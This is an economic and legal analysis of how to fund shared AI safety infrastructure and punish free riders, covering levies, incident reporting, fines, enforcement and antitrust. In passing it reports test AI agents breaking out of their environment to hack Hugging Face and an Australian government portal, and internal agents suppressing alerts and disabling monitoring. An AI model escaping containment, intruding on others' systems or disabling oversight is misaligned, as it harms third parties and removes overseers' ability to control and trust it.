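Zuckerberg rejects industry-wide coordination on safety standards. ETV Bharat reports Meta's position that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products, which implies that companies already have enough reason to be careful. This is plausible for failures that drive away customers or lead to successful lawsuits, but less so when most of the damage falls on others.

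Zuckerberg's argument also concerns only compliance, so it gives no reason to expect that companies will pay for shared safety infrastructure. Meta pays fees to the Frontier Model Forum and signed the White House accord, so in practice it accepts some joint work.

### Who gets paid and who gets penalised

Most of these arrangements have neither of the incentives that the earlier models recommend:

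| Arrangement | Payment for shared work | Cost to a developer that does not contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Research grants and staff who write free guidance | No access to private warnings |
| Hassabis's testing body | Would pay for tests, mostly with industry money | None, unless the law required testing |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Likely, but no announced budget | None announced |
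| White House accord | None | None |
| Embedded evaluators | None announced | None |

The Forum comes closest to paying those who supply a shared good, but its grants go mainly to outside researchers, and a member that reports a costly discovery to the others receives no payment for it. The Forum also comes closest to penalising free riders, because it withholds its warnings from non-members. This penalty is mild, since anyone can read the Forum's published guidance, and it does not apply to members that pay their fees but share nothing.

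The planned authority resembles the earlier pact among three of the five developers. An outsider would lose $6m by joining that pact, so the founders can't expect Meta or xAI to join the authority for financial reasons unless membership brings another benefit worth more than that.

A government could provide such a benefit by buying AI only from developers that belong to the authority and pay its dues. If public contracts were worth more than $6m in profit to each of the two outsiders, both would join. But the founders' power over their rivals would grow with the value of membership, so this rule would make it more important for someone other than the founders to approve the standards.

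## Why free riding on AI safety is hard to punish

A developer that does not pay for shared safety infrastructure can escape a penalty if any one step of enforcement fails. A government or industry body has to define what the developer owes, measure what it gave and prove the shortfall. It must then set a large enough penalty and find someone who can collect it without breaking competition law.

### Dividing the bill

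Suppose three developers must together pay $100m a year for shared infrastructure. Firm A has the most customers, firm B trains the largest models, and firm C employs the most people. What each one owes depends heavily on how the authority divides the total:

| | Firm A | Firm B | Firm C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI revenue | $30bn | $10bn | $10bn |
| Training computation (units of 10²⁶ operations) | 4 | 5 | 1 |
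| Employees | 3,000 | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Bill if based on revenue | $60m | $20m | $20m |
| Bill if based on training computation | $40m | $50m | $10m |
| Bill if based on headcount | $30m | $10m | $60m |

If the three firms vote, A and B will both choose headcount, and C will pay the most even though it does the least training. An authority that lets the firms choose the base therefore risks charging the outvoted firm the most.

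Headcount is also the easiest measure to manipulate. In this example a firm pays $10,000 a year for each employee, including safety researchers, and can cut its bill by using contractors or AI agents instead. Training computation is closer to the source of the danger, but it swings from year to year as firms start and finish large training runs, and outsiders mostly have to rely on the developer's own figures.

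Revenue appears in audited accounts, though a company that adds AI to its search engine or office software has to decide how much of its revenue comes from AI. If firm A counted only half of its $30bn, its bill would fall from $60m to $43m, and the other two would pay $29m each instead of $20m.

California already uses two of these measures, computation and revenue, in its frontier AI law, SB 53. The law applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates earned more than $500m in the previous year, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Counting affiliates stops a company from avoiding those duties by splitting itself up. A levy could use computation to decide who pays and revenue to decide how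 much. Errors in measuring computation would then matter only for firms near the threshold.

### Contributions that are not cash

Some developers will want to contribute work instead of money. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists several things they could do for each other, including testing one another's models, reporting incidents, pooling computing power and writing standards, but none of these has an agreed price.

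Suppose a developer owes $20m and offers computing time that its cloud customers would buy for $10m. If the time costs $4m to supply, crediting it at the customer price lets the developer settle half its debt for $4m. The developer can abuse credit for staff time in a similar way by lending the engineers it will miss least. A tool it releases for free may have cost $6m to write but be useless to anyone else, or the developer may have needed it anyway.

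Incident reports are easy to count, but the total isn't very informative because it depends on how the developer defines an incident. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026), OpenAI later told California's attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, though the company says it has found no other incident as severe. Yet the news site Axios, cited in Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of cases in which agents had acted outside acceptable bounds. If a fund gave $100,000 of credit per report, a developer could raise its credit from $8m for 80 reports to $1bn for 10,000 by broadening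 its definition of an incident.

A fund can avoid some of these arguments by publishing prices in advance. Suppose it offers $3m off a member's dues for a specified set of biology test questions. A developer that can write them for $1m will do so, and one that would have to spend $5m will pay its full dues instead. This works only for contributions the fund can describe beforehand. It would be safer to require incident reports from every member and give no credit for them, because paying per report rewards a developer for splitting one incident into ten.

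### When the developer holds the evidence

A missing incident report is much harder to spot than a missed payment. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, the victim of the July break-in, noticed and disclosed it before knowing who was behind it, and that OpenAI took responsibility five days later. A month earlier, an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal for health statistics, but the public did not learn of it until Australia's prime minister disclosed it in late September.

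Even a state with legal powers can struggle to get the facts. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation in September, subpoenaed OpenAI around the end of that month, and sued the company on 16 November. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* reports that the complaint accuses OpenAI of answering his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed his office several times. No court has ruled on the allegations.

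The lawsuit may produce the evidence, because each side in a civil case can demand documents from the other. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that this could lead to a fuller account of what happened. But this is a slow way to learn about an incident, and a settlement before trial could keep much of the material private.

The developer's own records may also be incomplete. The Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) mentions OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. A developer in that position might under-report without meaning to.

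Regular audits would help. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit of their compliance every year from 2028, and a draft federal bill released in June 2026 proposed two a year. An auditor can find unreported incidents by comparing a developer's reports with its internal log, but this won't reveal incidents that the developer never logged. Suppose the log lists 100 incidents that the developer should have reported, but it reported only 90. An auditor who checks 20 entries at random has about a 90% chance of finding at least one omission. If the developer left out only its most embarrassing incident, the chance is 20%, so an auditor should start with the most serious entries instead of sampling at random.

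California's approach relies on developers to disclose evidence about their own risks and on public bodies to check it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) supports the approach but says that the state will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation. Public evaluators can also lack access to models. Anthropic decided not to submit its Claude Mythos 5.1 model to the UK's AI Security Institute for testing before release, and the institute could not require it to, because British testing is voluntary.

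Companies may also fight disclosure rules in court. Elon Musk's xAI is suing California over a law that requires developers to publish a general description of their training data. xAI argues that the requirement violates its right to free speech, according to *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026), an opinion piece that supports the law. The trial court declined to block enforcement, and xAI has appealed. If xAI wins, a levy based on developers' public disclosures about training would be easier to challenge.

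Competitors could gather some evidence by testing each other's models. Fladgate reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are negotiating a binding agreement to do this. But the agreement would cover only models the companies sell, and about 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face incident were running an internal research model, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*. Tests of commercial models would not have revealed the danger.

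Employees can see what happens inside a company. SB 53 requires developers to set up internal channels for safety concerns. It also forbids them to retaliate against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue over retaliation. But the law does not pay whistleblowers, whereas the Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1m. Even 30% of SB 53's maximum fine for one violation would be $300,000, which may be less than an employee of a leading developer stands to lose in shares and future pay. Whistleblowers are also more likely to expose a hidden accident than a poor contribution, since few people would risk their career to reveal that their employer had lent the fund its weaker engineers.

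### Penalties that discourage reporting

Developers that fear penalties will report fewer incidents, as the Frontier Model Forum argues. Suppose a regulator fines developers $10m for each serious incident and discovers 20% of those they conceal. A developer that reports an incident pays $10m, while one that conceals it pays an average of 0.2 × $10m = $2m. To make reporting cheaper, the regulator would have to add a penalty of more than $40m for concealment. If it cuts the fine to $2m for developers that report promptly, even a small extra penalty for concealment makes reporting cheaper.

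In this example, a lower fine weakens the incentive to prevent incidents only for developers that would have reported them anyway. A developer that planned to conceal its incidents expected to pay $2m for each one. It still pays $2m, but now the rest of the industry learns what went wrong.

American aviation has used a similar bargain since the 1970s. Pilots can report their mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. An AI scheme would need similar limits, and a developer should lose its protection if it reports only after a victim has gone public.

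Australia is considering such a rule. On 10 November 2026, its government accepted 18 recommendations from a review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion, including one to explore legal protection for companies that report incidents, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). A parliamentary committee had also recommended expanding "limited use protections", which restrict how authorities can use information against the company that volunteered it. But the government did not mention these protections when it announced its planned AI law on 10 November. In the United States, a Senate bill introduced in July would set up a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents.

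### What current laws can fine

Once an authority has proved a violation, the law limits what it can charge. The main fines for developers of advanced models, as of early December 2026, are:

| Law or proposal | Status | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Fines possible since August 2026 | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15m, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | $1m per violation |
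| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | $1m for a first violation, $3m for later ones |
| Draft US federal bill of June 2026 | Not law | $1m a day |
| Australian proposal of November 2026 | No draft law yet | "Significant", amount not set |

The federal figure comes from *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Illinois's SB 315, which introduces the annual audits, follows the same general model as California's law.

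All of these measures concern compliance duties. SB 53, for example, lets the attorney general seek a fine if a large developer fails to publish its safety framework, breaks that framework, makes false statements about its compliance or fails to report a serious incident. The EU can also fine a developer for withholding information or refusing officials access to a model. The Australian proposal would require security controls, independent evaluation and rapid reporting of incidents.

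None of these laws fines a developer for refusing to fund a test suite, a public incident database or independent research. SB 53 includes a plan for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but the state or donors would have to fund it. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI* (2026) recounts that Sam Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, have compared AI safeguards to making driving safer through better roads and seat-belt laws. Governments have begun to require safeguards from individual developers, which are like seat belts in this comparison, but have not asked developers to pay for shared infrastructure, which is like the roads.

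The maximum fines vary widely between laws. Suppose a developer with $50bn of revenue skips a month of testing that it promised in its published framework, and gains $400m in profit by releasing its model early. The maximum EU fine is 3% of revenue, or $1.5bn, which would deter the developer if it expected more than a 27% chance of paying it. The maximum under SB 53 is $1m per violation. For the fines to exceed the gain, California would have to prove more than 400 violations, and under the draft federal bill the breach would have to last more than 400 days.

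A $1m fine is more useful against failure to publish a document. Suppose a developer would save $200,000 by not writing its safety framework. The fine would be five times the saving, and the developer would almost certainly have to pay it because anyone can see that the framework is missing. But if California added a duty to contribute to a common fund and kept the same cap, a developer in the earlier five-firm game would gain $6m by withholding its $10m and pay a fine of at most $1m.

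The most prominent enforcement action so far, Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI, relies on broader laws. According to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the suit makes claims under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, and seeks $2,500 from each defendant per violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. California courts sometimes count a separate violation for each person who received a misleading statement, which could make the total far larger.

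The other remedies Bonta seeks are a bigger threat to OpenAI. He wants the court to order changes to how the company tests its models and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has opened an industry-wide investigation, and 15 other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the Hugging Face incident. At least eight states are also suing over harm they say ChatGPT did to its users. All these actions concern how companies built, tested or sold their own products.

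### Finding someone to collect

The governments best placed to punish developers also benefit from them. California attracted $366bn of AI-related venture capital in 2026, according to a report cited by the Los Angeles Times, and about half was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. The boom helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. California still sued OpenAI, so economic dependence does not rule out enforcement. But a state might be less willing to risk driving a company away over unpaid dues than over an attack reported worldwide.

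The federal government is a customer as well as a regulator. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. In the same month, his administration used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models from public access, as Lau and colleagues recount. It lifted the controls by the end of the month. Washington can therefore exclude a developer from the market quickly. However, members of Congress from both parties demanded to know the legal basis for the decision. A developer that fears such action has a strong reason to stay on good terms with officials, but that will not lead it to pay its share of a common fund.

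Federal policy could also remove the states' power to punish. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that an executive order that month told several agencies to identify and challenge state AI laws the administration considered too burdensome. The proposed package containing the FRONTIER Act, a federal safety bill, would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). One of the bill's two main authors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that it would override only weaker state laws, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Her party won both houses of Congress in November, which improves the prospects for a stricter version.

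A developer can't avoid a levy on sales within a country by moving its headquarters, because it owes the same amount wherever it has its offices. If a foreign developer with no local property ignored a fine, the government could still block its sales. For example, a developer that earns $30m of profit a year in the country would pay a $10m annual levy to keep selling there, but one that earns $5m would leave. Large markets such as the United States and the European Union can therefore enforce contributions that a small country could not. The EU also requires most foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative within its borders, so that regulators have someone to deal with.

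Penalties are harder to apply to openly released models. Once people have downloaded a model, no government can recall every copy. The developer may earn nothing from it, so a levy on revenue might collect nothing. A government could instead charge the cloud companies that sell access to such models, but many users run them on their own machines. Free release also benefits researchers and small companies, so a charge high enough to discourage it would hurt them.

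Competitors are also unreliable enforcers because some of them own parts of each other. Microsoft holds about 27% of OpenAI, according to AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel*, and both sit on the board of the Frontier Model Forum. If the Forum fined OpenAI $100m, Microsoft's share of the loss would be about $27m. Amazon and Google also have large stakes in Anthropic. An industry body could require members to abstain from decisions about companies they partly own, but with six members that could leave very few votes.

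### When safety cooperation breaks competition law

The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements automatically, such as price-fixing. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", which means weighing the harm that an agreement does to competition against the ways in which it helps competition. The legal risk of the joint work that developers might do differs widely:

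| What developers do together | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Pay for a test suite that anyone can use | Low |
| Exchange technical warnings about attacks | Low, if they leave out prices and business plans |
| Set a minimum standard for releasing models | Higher if the standard keeps out safe rivals |
| Deny a free rider access to a shared tool | Higher if rivals need the tool to compete |
| Agree to delay or slow down new models | High |

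Companies that share technical warnings can rely on a 2014 statement by the FTC and the Department of Justice that properly designed sharing of information about computer attacks was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the statement covers technical information such as signs of an attack and ways to defend against it. The statement does not settle whether companies may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

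A joint standard is riskier because the companies that write it may use it against a competitor. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel electrical conduit faced competition from plastic pipe, and a private association was about to approve plastic in its widely adopted electrical safety code. The steel interests recruited more than 200 people to join the association and vote against the change, which was narrowly defeated. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to protect this conduct from antitrust liability, even though the steel makers had presented the change as a fire safety issue. Large AI developers could likewise use a biased safety test to delay or block a rival's model.

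If a group excludes a free rider, a court is most likely to treat the exclusion as an illegal boycott when the group controls something the firm needs in order to compete. But exclusion deters free riding only if the firm needs what it would lose. For example, withholding a test that every large customer demands would be an effective penalty but would give the firm good reason to sue, while withholding a logo would carry little legal risk but have little effect. The group would be legally safer if it published its dues, charged all firms by the same formula and admitted any firm that paid.

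An agreement to slow development carries the greatest risk, because a court could see it as a plan by competitors to restrict output. Holland & Knight note that the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. The Act requires courts to judge qualifying joint research by the rule of reason. If the partners notify the authorities in advance, it also limits damages to the plaintiff's actual loss instead of the usual three times that amount, which would save the defendants $200m on a loss of $100m. But the Act is about joint research, so it may not cover an agreement to hold back a product.

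A safety motive may not protect developers from antitrust law either. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule against engineers competing on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless and dangerous work. The court held that a defendant cannot justify restraining competition by claiming that competition itself is harmful. Developers that agreed to slow down because racing was unsafe would be making a similar claim.

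Legal uncertainty alone can discourage cooperation that would have been legal, as Felstead argues. Suppose a shared testing scheme would save a developer $10m but brings a 1 in 100 chance of a lawsuit that costs it $2bn. The expected legal cost is $20m, so the developer stays out. If clear guidance cut the chance to 1 in 1,000, the expected cost would fall to $2m and the developer would join. In December 2024, though, the FTC and the Department of Justice withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. They asked for comments on a replacement in early 2026 but had not issued one by the summer.

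### The request for an exemption

In the September essay that called for slower development, Dario Amodei of Anthropic also asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could hold certain conversations about safety. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. But OpenAI's chief lobbyist said his company needed no waiver for its safety talks with Anthropic and Google.

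Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports his argument that new rules would make it harder for start-ups to enter the market, and an exemption would let the established companies coordinate while protected from new competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

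Ferguson's objection is strong against an agreement among leading developers to set release standards or slow down, since they would decide both how fast they compete and what newcomers must do. It has less force against a levy that pays for tools anyone can use, because the leading developers would pay most of the levy and a start-up could use the tools to meet safety rules more cheaply.

Other antitrust officials mostly think existing law leaves enough room for cooperation on safety. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said legitimate joint work on safety and security is not illegal and so needs no exemption. Stanley Woodward, who runs the division now, invited developers to bring him specific concerns.

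The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) collected the views of antitrust experts from across the political spectrum. Most opposed an antitrust exemption but thought guidance would help. Several suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. One expert said industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for standards that suppress competition. Another doubted that agencies should weigh safety against competition at all, citing the 1978 engineers' case.

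A review letter would suit a proposed testing fund, because the founders could submit its rules on dues, access and expulsion before it opened. But the letter would describe only what the department itself intends to do, so an excluded rival or a state attorney general could still sue. Neither a letter nor an American exemption would bind competition authorities in Europe, where the same companies do business.

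Congress is considering a narrower measure than the companies requested. A proposal by senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, would let AI companies share information about loss of control over AI systems, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to steal data. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety As Industry Faces Pressure*, citing Bloomberg, says legislators added the proposal to the annual defence bill, which Congress was still negotiating at the start of December. As reported, the proposal would protect companies that share warnings but would not help them punish a company that withholds them.

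A levy set by statute would avoid most of these difficulties. Developers would not need to agree on who pays, and a company that thought its bill unfair could appeal a public agency's decision instead of suing a committee of its competitors.
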